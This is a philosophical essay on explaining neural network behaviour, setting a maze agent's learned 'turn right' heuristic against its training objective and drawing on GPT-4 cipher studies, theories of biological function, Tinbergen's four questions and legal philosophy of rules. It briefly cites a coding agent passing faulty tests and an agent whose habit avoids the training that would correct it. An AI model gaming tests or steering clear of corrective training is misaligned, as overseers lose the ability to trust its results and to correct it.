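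This kind of explanation doesn't depend on a network's history. If a random number generator happened to produce a network that could recognise objects as well as a trained one, it too would probably need units that respond to edges. The two networks with identical weights are therefore a problem only for selection explanations. However, this kind of explanation takes the network's success as given. It shows why a successful network would need edge detectors, but we need the training history to explain why this network succeeds.

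Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs, in a 2023 paper on using networks to ask "why" questions about minds and brains, recommend the same method for human behaviour. People are much worse at recognising upside-down faces than upright ones, and the difference is larger for faces than for most other things. Researchers found a similar drop in networks trained to recognise faces, but not in networks trained only to recognise objects. This suggests that the effect comes from the demands of recognising faces. That would be hard to test without such networks, since nobody can raise a person or evolve a species without any need to recognise faces. Cao and Yamins likewise point out that we can rerun a network's optimisation but know only indirectly how a brain evolved.

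In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues review the dispute over such claims. Part of the dispute is about what counts as an explanation. Some philosophers accept that describing the constraints on a system can explain it. Others require an accurate account of its causal structure, and do not think a network explains anything if it only predicts neurons' responses. Other critics object to the evidence, and some argue that networks cannot explain how people categorise images because the networks rely too much on texture. Colaço and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers fed recorded brain activity into a network. Even activity from the early visual areas reproduced the network's performance only when the researchers fed it into a late layer, which counts against a neat match between the network's layers and the brain's visual areas.

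Cao and Yamins can reply that the networks' task was only similar to the one that shaped our eyes and brains, so we should expect some differences. That is reasonable, but the same reply could excuse any mismatch. It would be more convincing if we could measure how constraining a task is without looking at how similar its solutions are. The definition of "harder" doesn't give us this measure, because for most pairs of tasks, such as recognising faces and adding numbers, neither set of solutions contains the other. Cao and Yamins also accept that some features of brains may be accidents of history, and that their method can't explain those. The same must be true of some features of networks, such as the small wobble before the fork that makes no difference to the reward.

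### Predicting errors from the objective

If the objective helps to explain what networks do, someone who knows it should be able to predict behaviour that would otherwise be surprising. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tried this with language models. They call their approach "teleological" and compare it with predictions about animals. Clark's nutcracker buries thousands of seeds a year and has to find them months later, so we would expect it to remember places better than related birds that depend less on buried seeds, and experiments show that it does.

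Because language models are trained mainly to predict internet text, McCoy and colleagues expected them to do better when the correct answer was a probable piece of text, even in tasks where probability should be irrelevant. One such task is decoding shift ciphers, which are messages with shifted letters. A simple procedure finds the only correct decoding.

Their argument uses Bayes' rule. For a given input, the most probable output is the one that maximises

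P(input | output) × P(output)

If the network had learned the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every output but the correct one, so the second factor wouldn't matter. A trained network is unlikely to be that precise. Suppose it gives the coded message a probability of 0.9 under the correct decoding and 0.05 under a wrong one. If the two sentences are equally common in ordinary text, the correct one is 18 times as probable. If the wrong sentence is 100 times more common, it is more than 5 times as probable as the correct one. McCoy and colleagues expect the network to behave like a system that multiplies these two numbers, but they don't claim that it actually does so.

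The test of this prediction started with 100 sentences from a news site. Replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length produced less probable versions, and shuffling the words of those produced very improbable ones. When the cipher shifted letters by 13 places, GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the probable sentences but only 13% of the very improbable ones. Its mistakes also fit the prediction, since it tended to replace odd words with more likely ones. For example, it changed the unusual name "Annathon" to "Annabeth".

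They also predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of the same difficulty. People on internet forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and explanations of ciphers often use shifts of 1 and 3. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with each of these shifts, and fewer than 3% with any other. It decoded 82% with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but 2% with a shift of 2. This difference would be very strange if it had learned a general procedure.

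Alphabetical order is about 150 times more common on the internet than reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted 80% of lists correctly in alphabetical order and 32% in reverse. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80%. However, GPT-4 did better with cipher shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, although 13 was by far the most common in the web text the researchers searched. They suggest that GPT-4's training text may have differed from the text they searched.

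These predictions are impressive, and making them didn't require looking inside GPT-4. But besides the objective, McCoy and colleagues relied on what internet text contains and on the fact that neural networks estimate probabilities imperfectly. If the internet were full of messages with a shift of 2, the same objective should have produced a model that was good at decoding them. Someone who would stop at the heuristic could add that "favour probable sentences" is itself a heuristic, and that knowing it lets us predict the same errors without mentioning training. It does, but the rule is vague about which sentences count as probable, and the obvious way to make it more precise is to consult the model's training text.

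McCoy and colleagues tested the effect of changing the objective in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), which examines OpenAI's o1. OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning to reason through problems in steps before answering, probably in addition to next-word prediction. The researchers found that o1 did much better than earlier models on rare tasks but was still sensitive to probability. Its accuracy on the cipher was 47% for the least probable sentences and 92% for the most probable. It also tended to reason at greater length before giving an improbable answer. The difference between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared, but it returned when the researchers made some tasks harder. For example, o1 was worse at reverse alphabetical order when all the words began with the same letter.

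McCoy and colleagues say that both results fit their approach, because training for reasoning should improve o1's accuracy and training on text should leave it sensitive to probability. They may be right, but this fit is weaker evidence than the original predictions. If we can credit a model's successes to one objective and its failures to the other, almost any mix of successes and failures will fit, unless we say in advance how much each objective should matter.

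Reasoning in steps doesn't remove the effect in older models either. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, found that accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, which suggests that each extra step brings a risk of error. But accuracy was also higher for probable sentences, and it jumped at a shift of 13, even though that shift takes the most steps if the model can count in either direction. So the models seem to rely on a mixture of procedure, habit and probability.

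There is little evidence about more recent models. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) tested GPT-4o on ciphers with a shift of 12. In the condition where it did best, the model got 36% of natural texts and 20% of random ones exactly right, a difference in the direction the objective predicts. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested a way of generating better instructions for models. The instructions helped most with uncommon shifts, and they also helped some weaker reasoning models. Nobody seems to have repeated the original comparison of probable and improbable sentences on the much stronger models of 2025 and 2026. These models may well decode nearly everything correctly, in which case a harder test would be needed to show whether the effect has gone.

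### Whether a network can make a mistake without a standard

When GPT-4 decodes a message into a more probable sentence than the correct one, we call this a mistake. Describing the heuristic or the weights doesn't explain why it is a mistake, because both work the same way whether the output is right or wrong. People who bring in the objective argue that it provides the standard for judging the output, and they can draw on philosophers who explain a thing's function by the effects it was selected for.

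In his 1973 paper *Functions*, Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Hearts both pump blood and make a thumping noise, but they are there because they pump, so only pumping is their function. On Wright's account, unlike Cummins's, a part's function explains why the part is there. For the maze agent, Wright's account gives the same result as Garson's theory, since the right-turning weights are there because they took the agent to exits.

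Wright's formula counts too many effects as functions. Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist whose rubber hose springs a leak and releases chlorine, which knocks the scientist out before he can repair it. The leak persists because it releases gas, and the gas results from the leak, but nobody would say that releasing gas is the leak's function. Turner's raspberry-seeker raises the same problem for networks. Its habit of avoiding the blueberry maze persists because it prevents the training that would change the habit. By Wright's formula, preventing training would be the habit's function, although the reward never favoured it.

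Ruth Millikan's 1984 account is stricter. Roughly, a thing has a *proper function* if it is a copy of earlier things that were copied because of some effect they had. That effect is the thing's function, even if the thing rarely produces it. The function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, though very few do. Requiring copying rules out the leaking hose, but it also makes it less clear that the theory applies to networks, because gradient descent changes a single network instead of copying the successful members of a population. We might count the weights after each step as an altered copy of the weights before it, or follow Garson in accepting retention as well as copying. Millikan accepted that an exact double of a person, formed by accident, would have no proper functions. By the same reasoning, a network with random weights could never malfunction, even if it behaved exactly like a trained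 one.

Some people find that hard to accept, since we would probably still say that the random network got the cipher wrong. If someone asks it to decode a message and it returns a sentence other than the one encoded, the answer is wrong. That standard comes from the task we set and doesn't depend on the network's history. So calling an output a "mistake" does require a standard beyond the heuristic, but that standard could be the designer's intention or the user's request instead of the training objective.

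These candidates can conflict. When the coding agent from the essay on behavioural selection passes another faulty test, it does what its training selected, but its developers would still call the program wrong. Similarly, in a document full of wrong sums, a language model that continues with another wrong sum might be doing what next-word prediction selected it to do, though the arithmetic is wrong. The selected function is the better standard if we want to know whether a part is doing what it did during training, but the person who wanted the message decoded cares whether the answer is correct.

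## The view that the two explanations answer different questions

Some people claim to explain why the maze agent turned right by its learned heuristic alone, while others also appeal to its training objective. A pluralist thinks both explanations can succeed, because "why did it turn right?" can express more than one question. Biologists have tried to settle arguments this way for more than sixty years, with mixed results.

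### Mayr's warbler and Tinbergen's four questions

In 1961 the biologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had set off south on the night of 25 August. One answer is that the shorter days had made the bird ready to leave, and a mass of cold air arrived that night. Another is that warblers eat insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter, so natural selection has given them genes that make them leave in time. Mayr called the causes in the first answer *proximate* and those in the second *ultimate*. He thought biologists needed both, and had often quarrelled because one side was talking about proximate causes and the other about ultimate ones.

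The ultimate answer doesn't require the warbler to be trying to survive the winter. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* explains that Mayr's "why" question is another kind of "how" question, about ancestors that migrated and reproduced. Similarly, training can explain why the maze agent turns right even if the agent has no goal.

Two years later the animal behaviour researcher Niko Tinbergen distinguished four questions. *Tinbergen's four questions* (Nesse, 2018) gives the usual arrangement, in which questions about mechanism and development are proximate, and questions about evolutionary history and survival value are evolutionary. Tinbergen was writing about animals, but we can try asking his questions about the maze agent.

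| Question | The warbler | The maze agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism: how does it work? | Short days make the bird ready, and cold air sets it off | A unit that responds to forks activates the output "right" |
| Development: how did it arise in this individual? | The bird grew a nervous system that responds to day length | Training raised the chance of a right turn from a half to nearly 1 |
| Evolutionary history: what did it come from? | Migration evolved over many generations of ancestors | There is none, unless the designer started from an older agent's weights |
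| Survival value: what good does it do? | The bird avoids a winter without food | The agent reached 95 of the 100 training exits |

Training doesn't fit this division well. It is how the individual agent developed, so it is a proximate cause. But it also played roughly the same role for the agent as selection did for the warbler, because it kept the right-turning because of its results. We therefore can't simply call the heuristic the proximate explanation and the objective the ultimate one.

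Conley (2020), in *Mayr and Tinbergen*, argues that people usually misread Mayr's distinction between proximate and ultimate causes as a neat division of Tinbergen's questions, with mechanism and development on one side and history and survival value on the other. On Conley's reading, Mayr was separating two scientifically respectable ways to talk about purpose, one for systems that follow a program and one for systems that selection has adapted. Conley also denies that Mayr wanted to exclude proximate causes from evolutionary explanations.

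Other critics blame the word "ultimate". Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues (2013), in *More on how and why*, complain that biologists use it for both a trait's history and its function, and that even two commentaries defending the term disagreed about its meaning. They add that a function isn't a cause, since the food a bird finds in the south can't have made it set off. According to *Review of From Darwin to Derrida by David Haig*, Haig likewise separates "how did it come to be so?" from "what is it for?". The agent's small wobble before the fork, for example, has a history in training but no function.

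The explanation "it turned right because training rewarded it for reaching exits" is ambiguous in the same way, since it could describe either how the agent acquired the habit or the habit's function.

### Dretske's two causes and Marr's three levels

The philosopher Fred Dretske divided causes differently in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Suppose a dog has learned to expect food when a bell rings, and it hears the bell and salivates. The bell is the *triggering cause*, which sets off the salivation. The earlier pairing of the bell with food is the *structuring cause*, which explains why the bell has this effect on the dog. For the maze agent, the fork is the triggering cause and training is the structuring cause. The heuristic describes the connection that training built and the fork activates, so it is neither kind of cause.

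Dretske also held that behaviour is the whole process in which something inside a system produces a movement, not just the movement. On this view, explaining the agent's behaviour includes explaining why its fork unit produces right turns, so training belongs in the explanation. If "the turn" means only the movement, the fork and the weights are enough. Two people could therefore agree about every cause and still disagree about whether the explanation was complete, because they meant different things by "behaviour".

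David Marr's three levels, set out in *Vision* (1982), concern a computation and not its history. One of his examples was a cash register. At the *computational level*, we ask what the register computes and why that is the right thing to compute. It adds, and addition suits shopping because, for instance, buying nothing should cost nothing and the order of the goods shouldn't affect the bill. At the *algorithmic level*, we ask how it represents numbers and what procedure it follows, such as adding the last digits first and carrying. The *implementation level* concerns the physical parts that carry out the procedure, such as cogs or transistors.

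When Llama3-8B completes "226 − 68 =", it computes a difference, it does so by adding up the support from many heuristics, and its later layers of neurons carry this out. These statements describe the network at Marr's three levels, and all of them can be true. But none of the levels covers how the network came to be this way. Marr's question about why a computation is appropriate is closer to Tinbergen's question about survival value than to a question about origins. We could answer it even for a network whose weights came from a random number generator.

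### Right rather than left, and this rule rather than another

A more general way to separate questions that look alike, used by philosophers, is to state the alternative. A *contrastive question* has the form "Why did this happen rather than that?" In a story Alan Garfinkel used as an illustration, a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton said that was where the money was. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. On Peter Lipton's account, roughly, a good answer cites a cause that made the difference between what happened and the alternative.

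In the left-exit maze, the agent turned right rather than left because its fork unit was connected to the output "right". If that connection had led to "left", the agent would have turned left. The position of the exit made no difference, because the agent would have turned right wherever the exit was.

The question "Why does it have this rule rather than another?" is still incomplete, because the other rule isn't specified. If the other rule is "turn left", the position of the exits in training made the difference, not the reward.

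The reward does make the difference if we ask why the agent has a rule that usually reaches exits rather than one that usually misses them. Suppose the designer had kept the original mazes but given a reward of 1 for hitting a wall and 0 for reaching the exit. An agent that couldn't see the exit and turned right with probability p would then have had an expected reward of

0.05p + 0.95(1 − p) = 0.95 − 0.9p

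This falls as p rises, so training would have produced a left-turner that missed 95 exits.

If the alternative is "go towards the exit", the main difference is that the network could hardly detect exits when training began. So explaining the rule by the objective answers one of these questions well and the others poorly or incompletely.

Researchers meet a similar ambiguity when they ask which training examples are responsible for a model's behaviour. Some methods estimate an example's average effect over many training runs, each with the data reshuffled. Others estimate its effect on one particular model, given the training run that produced it. The results can differ because examples that come late in training have more influence. A maze that happened to come last could matter a lot to this agent but very little on average over the shuffled runs. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in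 *Position*, say that the two kinds of method answer different questions and that researchers often confuse them.

### How interpretability researchers draw the line

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, makes a distinction much like Mayr's. In a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she says that most interpretability research tries to explain how a model works, whereas she tries to explain why it works that way. Researchers might find a neuron that activates when a model is about to write French, and might get more French by increasing its activation, but they still wouldn't know why the model works this way.

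*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* divides the work in a similar way. It proposes "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of training that would help explain how mechanisms form. The paper expresses the hope that this theory will do for interpretability what evolution does for biology, but predicts that it will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. It also draws an analogy with Marr's levels, placing learning mechanics at the level of implementation, interpretability at the level of algorithms, and the study of a model's abilities and goals at the computational level. The analogy is rough, as the paper acknowledges, because Marr's implementation level concerns what carries out a computation, while a theory of training also has to explain how that came to exist.

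Biderman and colleagues, who include Saphra, accept that it is useful to ask why a model did X on input Y, for example when a company needs to vouch for a product, but they call this question "fundamentally limited". They think it is more scientific to ask why the model developed the behaviour, because an account of the training process can apply to any model that the process produces. This is a good reason to want an account of training, but it doesn't show that an account of one network's weights is incomplete as an account of that network. Some descriptions of mechanisms also generalise. Biderman and colleagues cite a study in which high-level mechanisms stayed consistent across training stages and model sizes, even though the particular neurons involved changed.

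Researchers who confuse the two questions can make mistakes. Some image classifiers contain neurons that respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. When researchers prevented such neurons from forming during training, performance improved. Later work found that the neurons were left over from an early stage of training. Someone who looked only at the finished network could wrongly conclude that it has these neurons because it needs them to recognise cats.

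Training can also provide evidence about how a finished network works. In *How a model got its weights*, Trott describes a study of how language models distinguish the meanings of "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In a very small model, certain attention heads began to link "lamb" to the informative word at about the time the model started to tell the meanings apart. Switching off these heads made no difference early in training. Once the ability had appeared, switching them off impaired performance but did not remove the ability entirely, and in larger models other heads could partly compensate.

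*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes this use of training, as a tool for answering questions about the model, from research that tries to explain how mechanisms form and change. Someone whose explanation stops at the heuristic can still use evidence from training, because that evidence doesn't have to be part of the explanation.

Research on training can show when a mechanism formed without explaining why it formed, which is the question people bring in the objective to answer. Trott reports that language models' predictions first come to resemble the frequencies of single words, then of word pairs, and then of longer sequences. This describes the models' development without mentioning the objective. Trott brings in the objective to explain why they start with single words. Favouring common words such as "the" is the easiest way for a model to lower its loss when it has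 learned nothing else about a language.

### Whether the dispute goes away

The pluralist seems to be right about the turn in the left-exit maze. The same explanation covers why the trained network and its random twin turned right rather than left, but how they got their weights has a different explanation for each. These claims are compatible.

But distinguishing the questions doesn't always end an argument. Some researchers explain human cooperation partly by people's willingness to punish those who don't cooperate. Critics object that the satisfaction people get from punishing is only a proximate cause, which leaves open why evolution produced minds that enjoy it. Laland and colleagues reply that institutions for punishing norm-breakers can create selection for cooperation, so they can also belong in the evolutionary explanation. As *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*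 points out, both camps still want to keep the two kinds of explanation apart, but they disagree about what belongs in the evolutionary one.

Similar feedback occurs in reinforcement learning, where the maze agent's early habit of turning right helped keep it from learning to go towards exits. A full explanation of why the agent ended up with this rule must therefore include the heuristic it used earlier in training as well as the objective.

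Prediction is a harder problem for the pluralist. "Which way will the agent turn in a new maze with the exit on the left?" is a single question. Someone who knows only that training rewarded reaching exits might say left, while someone who has traced the circuit will say right. They can't both be correct, and the pluralist can't resolve the conflict by saying that they are answering different questions. Saphra herself says that knowing why a model works as it does matters for predicting its future behaviour.

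Suppose the designer has not looked inside the agent and has watched it only in right-exit mazes. From earlier runs, she knows that 80% of agents trained this way always turn right and 20% go to the exit. Both kinds behave the same in right-exit mazes, so her observations don't change these odds. She should expect a right turn in a left-exit maze with probability 0.8. If she then sees the agent turn right in one such maze, she can rule out that it is an exit-seeker. The probability of a right turn in the next left-exit maze becomes 1, and her knowledge of earlier runs no longer affects it.

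So facts about training do compete with facts about the mechanism, but only as evidence and only while the designer is unsure what the mechanism is. She also drew on more than the training objective. If she had known only that training rewarded reaching exits, she might well have bet on the exit-seeker, which earns more reward.

With large models, researchers are usually in the designer's position before she sees the left-exit maze. Biderman and colleagues warn that an apparent mechanism may only reflect the examples used to find it. They recommend testing it on inputs where it should still work but competing shortcuts fail. They cite models that did well on standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but relied on syntactic shortcuts that failed in controlled tests. Anyone who assumed that these models had learned what the standard tests were meant to measure would have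 wrongly expected them to pass the controlled ones. Tracing a circuit on the standard examples alone might not have prevented the mistake, since the shortcut and the intended rule give the same answer on most of those examples.

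## Legal philosophy on whether a rule is a reason or a summary of reasons

A driver stops at a red light at three in the morning, although she can see that the road is empty in every direction. She might say that she stopped because the law requires it. She might instead say that stopping at red lights prevents collisions, but here there is nobody to collide with. The maze agent's wrong turn is similar, because the rule "turn right" covers the left-exit maze even though turning right doesn't lead to the exit.

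Some legal philosophers hold that the rule is itself a reason for the driver to stop, while others hold that it only sums up reasons the driver already has and adds nothing to them. These philosophers were writing about people and laws, so their arguments apply to networks only by analogy. But they have worked out in detail what it would take for a rule to replace the reasons behind it.

### Rawls on two kinds of rule

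In *Two Concepts of Rules*, Rawls (1955) imagines a son asking his father why a man went to jail yesterday. The father answers that the man robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the son had asked why people put other people in jail at all, the father might have said that it protects good people from bad ones. A judge has to give the first kind of answer, and a legislator has to give the second.

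Rawls used this distinction to defend utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever has the best consequences. A critic had objected that a utilitarian would have to approve of hanging an innocent man if this deterred enough crime. Rawls replied that we must first say who would have the power to do this. He imagined an institution called "telishment", whose officials may frame innocent people when they think it would benefit society. Nobody would know whether a convict was guilty, and people would fear being next, so the institution would probably do more harm than good. A utilitarian can therefore reject it, even if framing someone would have good consequences on one occasion.

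Rawls thinks philosophers overlook the distinction because they picture rules as summaries. On the *summary view of rules*, people first decide particular cases by asking what would be best. When similar cases keep coming up, they record the usual answer as a rule to save time and avoid mistakes. For example, someone might decide in several cases that it would be best not to tell a dying man what his illness is, and then make this a rule. Anyone may set the rule aside when a case looks unusual. People who could work out the best action instantly and without error would have no use for such rules. The nineteenth-century legal philosopher John Austin, whom Rawls quotes, called them "handy abridgments" of the considerations behind them.

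On the *practice view*, a rule comes before the actions it governs because it makes them possible. Nobody could steal a base without the game of baseball, though they could still throw a ball or run. If a batter asked for four strikes because that would be best on this occasion, people would think he was joking. If he argued that baseball would be better with four strikes, he would be proposing to reform the game, not playing it. Similarly, people could not have learned from past cases that keeping promises is usually best, because without the rule there would have been no promises to keep.

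Rawls says that some rules fit one view, some fit the other, and many are hard to classify. The maze agent's rule, "turn right", is one of the hard ones. We can describe a right turn without mentioning any rule, as the summary view requires. But the summary view also lets people set a rule aside when it would give a bad result, and the agent can't do that.

Rawls's distinction between judging a rule and judging an act applies here. The network couldn't distinguish the mazes at the start of training, so the reward could favour turning right only as a general policy, even though turning right was the wrong choice in 5 of them.

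### Raz's arbitrator

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought a rule could replace the reasons behind it even when it doesn't define the action. He explained this with the example of an arbitrator, whose decision both sides of a dispute have agreed to accept.

Suppose a tree has fallen on the fence between two gardens and the neighbours disagree about who should pay. The arbitrator has to consider reasons that already apply to them, such as whose tree it was and whether its owner knew it was rotten. *Law's Authority is not a Claim to Preemption* (Ehrenberg, 2013) follows Raz in calling this requirement the dependence thesis. The arbitrator decides that the tree's owner must pay. Should she now add this decision to the reasons she weighed?

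Raz thought she should not add the decision to her other reasons, because she would be counting the same reasons twice. Suppose the reasons for her to pay have a weight of 5 and the reasons against have a weight of 4. If the decision carries the weight of the reasons it rests on, adding it gives 10 against 4, although no one has learned anything new about the tree. So the decision should replace the reasons that the arbitrator was supposed to weigh, a view Raz called the pre-emption thesis.

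He had another argument for it. On his account, an authority is normally legitimate when people act better on the reasons that apply to them by following its directions than by judging for themselves. If the tree's owner reopened the question whenever she disagreed with the arbitrator, she would lose this advantage. A decision can bind her even when it is wrong. Moore (2023) explains in *Requiem for a Concept* that the arbitrator has to take the relevant reasons into account but doesn't have to weigh them correctly.

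Raz used the term *exclusionary reason* for a reason not to act on certain other reasons. A friend's request gives us a new reason to weigh against the others. In Raz's view, an order from someone with authority over us gives us a new reason and also excludes some of the reasons against obeying it. He thought promises, decisions and rules worked the same way. In one of his examples, Ann has until midnight to accept a complicated investment, but she is too tired and upset to trust her judgement, so she turns it down. She says she is rejecting it because she has a reason not to act on its merits tonight, not because the reasons against it are stronger.

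According to Moore, when Raz called a reason excluded, he always meant that we should not be *motivated* by it. On Raz's view, we may still think about the reason, and it still counts in favour of the action. Ann may go through the arguments for the investment to amuse herself, as long as she doesn't act on them.

It is also debatable whether the law itself demands that people exclude their contrary reasons. Raz sometimes suggested that it does, but Ehrenberg argues that the law claims only a right to have people follow its directions, and that people exclude those reasons themselves when they accept its authority. A parent may tell a child not to touch the stove because it will burn him, because that will hurt, and because "I'm the mommy". The overlap doesn't matter to the parent, who only wants the child to keep away from the stove, but someone who has to add up the reasons must avoid counting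 the same one twice.

### Rules that do not say what they are for

Raz held that a reason for an action is a fact that shows something good about it. The fact that a film is funny, for example, is a reason to watch it because it shows what would be good about watching it. This raises a puzzle for his view about how a rule such as "Stop at red lights" can be a reason. It is an *opaque rule*, one that states what must be done without showing what is good about doing it.

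Raz's answer, as Hass describes it in *The Opaqueness of Rules*, separates what justifies a rule from what justifies the action it requires. The benefits of traffic rules may justify giving some authority the power to make them, but those benefits don't in themselves justify stopping at this light. The driver should stop because a proper authority made the rule, whatever its content. So a bad rule can bind people, and the driver on the empty road can have a reason to stop even though stopping there does no good.

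Learned heuristics are opaque in a similar way. Suppose a second designer rewards an agent for hitting walls, and 95 of the 100 training mazes have the exit on the left. Turning right then earns a reward in 95 mazes, as it did for the original agent, so training would produce a right-turner in both cases. Someone who found the rule "turn right" in one of these networks could infer that right turns had usually earned more reward than left turns, but not what the reward was for.

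### Hass's case against rules as reasons

Hass calls the view that a rule can itself be a reason the *reflexivity thesis*, and the view that a rule only restates other reasons the *paraphrastic thesis*. Hass defends a version of the second, and first accuses Raz of inconsistency. If J is the justification of a rule, R is the rule and φ is the action it requires, we would normally expect justification to be transitive:

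If J justifies R, and R justifies φ, then J justifies φ

Raz denied that the considerations justifying a rule in themselves justify an action the rule requires, and he called this lack of transitivity one of the most important features of rules. But he also said that those considerations *indirectly* justify the action, because it accords with a justified rule. Hass objects that indirect justification is exactly what transitivity gives us, so Raz can't deny one and accept the other.

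This objection seems hasty. Raz could have meant that preventing collisions justifies stopping on the empty road only because it justifies a rule that covers the road, not because it shows anything good about stopping there. That position is consistent, though "lack of transitivity" is a confusing name for it.

Hass next argues that rules are less opaque than they look. Someone who makes a rule has to choose it over the alternatives, and people choose what they think is better in some way. So if we know that an authority deliberately made a rule, we know that it thought the rule would be good to have. The authority may be wrong, but Hass replies that lawmakers sometimes know what is valuable, and that beliefs come in degrees. If the authority is rightly 90% confident that requiring an action is valuable, then, other things being equal, there is a 90% chance that doing it is valuable too.

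But other things are often not equal. Turning right reaches the exit in 95 of the 100 training mazes, so if we know nothing else about one of those mazes, turning right has a 95% chance of working. Once we see that the exit is on the left, the chance is zero. The driver who can see that the road is empty is in much the same position. Hass accepts that rules remain somewhat opaque, so how they can be reasons is still a puzzle.

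Hass's main argument uses a principle called *presumptive sufficiency*, which says roughly that a reason settles what we should do unless something cancels or defeats it. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend at the station. If your friend releases you from the promise, that cancels your reason to go. If your kitchen catches fire, the promise still gives you a reason to go, but the need to put out the fire is a stronger reason and defeats it.

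Hass argues that nothing about a rule cancels its justification. A driver who doesn't know why the law requires her to stop still has the reason that justifies the law, because not knowing a reason doesn't remove it. If nothing defeats the justification, it already settles what we should do, and the rule merely restates it. If something does defeat the justification, the rule fails too, at least as a conclusive reason. Suppose a government requires foreign-born citizens to register with the police in order to reduce crime, and critics show conclusively that registration doesn't reduce crime and would be wrong even if it did. Hass argues that the law's existence is not enough to give those citizens a reason to register.

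Hass finds support for this in the law. In 1649, a jury acquitted the English radical John Lilburne of treason although, as Hass tells it, his conduct met the legal definition. In 2006, the Canadian Supreme Court said that juries have no right to refuse to apply the law, but do have the power to refuse when their consciences leave them no other course. This shows that officials sometimes decline to act on a rule whose justification fails, but Hass concedes that the rule might still have given them some reason to follow it. Hart, Fuller and Schauer disagreed on the separate question of what officials should do in such cases.

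The more serious difficulty is that without the rule, drivers would have no reason to stop at red lights. They would still have a reason to avoid collisions, but that reason doesn't involve lights. Similarly, the need to avoid collisions could justify a rule to drive on the left or on the right, but it doesn't determine which side to use until there is a rule. In both cases, the rule seems to add something to its justification.

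Hass responds to the objection about red lights by pointing out that many rules regulate conduct that would matter anyway. Blocking a wheelchair ramp, for example, unjustly impedes people whether or not the law forbids it. For red lights, Hass suggests that the action the law really requires is conforming to the rule's purpose. But if the law required only that drivers avoid collisions, the driver on the empty road could satisfy it by driving through the red light, which traffic law does not allow. Hass's argument therefore works better for ramps than for traffic lights.

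In Hass's strict sense, obeying a rule means doing what it requires because the rule requires it. A driver who stops because her passenger asks her to has done what the law requires but hasn't obeyed it. If rules only restate other reasons, Hass concludes, nobody can obey them in this sense, which many people would find hard to accept.

### Whether anyone needs exclusionary reasons

Other critics accept that rules can give us reasons but doubt that they exclude other reasons. Some think a rule gives us a strong reason that outweighs the others. The philosopher David Enoch thinks a rule changes the circumstances so that reasons we already had now apply. Once other drivers expect everyone to stop at red lights, for example, anyone who wants to avoid a collision has a reason to stop.

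Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, argues that we never need exclusionary reasons to decide what to do. We can describe Ann's decision just as well as a weighing of ordinary reasons. If, in her present state, she thinks the investment is as likely to lose £10,000 as to gain £8,000, turning it down is the better bet, and her tiredness matters because it stops her from finding out more. Himma also notes that Raz admitted that ordinary language doesn't clearly reflect exclusionary reasons. He argues that if rational people rarely use them, this is because good reasoning doesn't require them.

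Moore separates cases that Raz treated together. When a weather forecaster predicts rain, our reasons for and against a picnic stay the same, because fresh air is still good and getting wet is still bad. We have only learned which of them will apply today. An earlier decision can be similar if we were calmer and better informed when we made it, because it is then evidence of what is best. On this view, some of what Raz called exclusion is only a sensible way to use evidence.

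The best defence of Raz is that people who keep weighing the reasons for themselves will often do worse than if they deferred. Suppose the arbitrator is right in 90% of disputes and the tree's owner in 70%, their errors are independent, and each dispute has only two possible outcomes. They disagree in 34% of cases (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), and the arbitrator is right in about 79% of those disagreements (0.27 / 0.34). If the owner followed the arbitrator only when she agreed, she would always be acting on her own judgement and would be right 70% of the time, compared with 90% if she always deferred.

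Himma could reply that the arbitrator's reliability is itself a strong, ordinary reason to defer, and this seems right. But someone who weighs everything must still avoid counting the reasons behind the arbitrator's decision twice. In practice, that means leaving those reasons out or giving them less weight, which has much of the effect of an exclusionary reason. So the critics may be right that exclusionary reasons are not a separate kind of reason, but Raz still seems right that a decision can stand in for the reasons behind it.

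### From rules to learned heuristics

If a learned heuristic only summarised the considerations behind it, citing it would add nothing to them. Anyone who knew that 95 of the 100 training exits were on the right would learn nothing more from "turn right". This view is hard to fault for the 95 right-exit mazes, because the heuristic and the position of the exit both lead us to expect a right turn.

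The left-exit maze shows that the heuristic is more than a summary. Someone who could see the exit and treated "turn right" as a summary would set the rule aside, but the agent turns right anyway. If the designer moved every exit to the left and did no more training, the agent would still turn right at every fork. The heuristic therefore explains the agent's behaviour even where the reasons for it no longer hold, much as the arbitrator's decision is based on certain reasons and then replaces them.

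Explanations of networks can also involve something like double counting. Someone might say that the agent turned right because it always turns right, and also because most of the training exits were on the right. This sounds like two separate causes, but the exits affected the turn only by giving the agent its rule. That is why its random twin turns right just as reliably.

However, legal rules differ from learned heuristics in important ways. On Ehrenberg's account, a rule excludes our other reasons only if we accept the authority behind it. The driver can think about the traffic law, disagree with it and drive on. The maze agent never accepted "turn right" and couldn't consult or reject it, so it can follow the rule only in the sense that its behaviour matches it, which isn't obedience in the strict sense.

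The toy agent doesn't exclude the position of the exit either, since that position has no influence on what it does. A network that computes where the exit is and then turns right regardless would be a closer parallel, but even that network just doesn't use the information. A person with an exclusionary reason *ought* not to act on certain considerations, and we can't learn from a network's weights what it ought to do.

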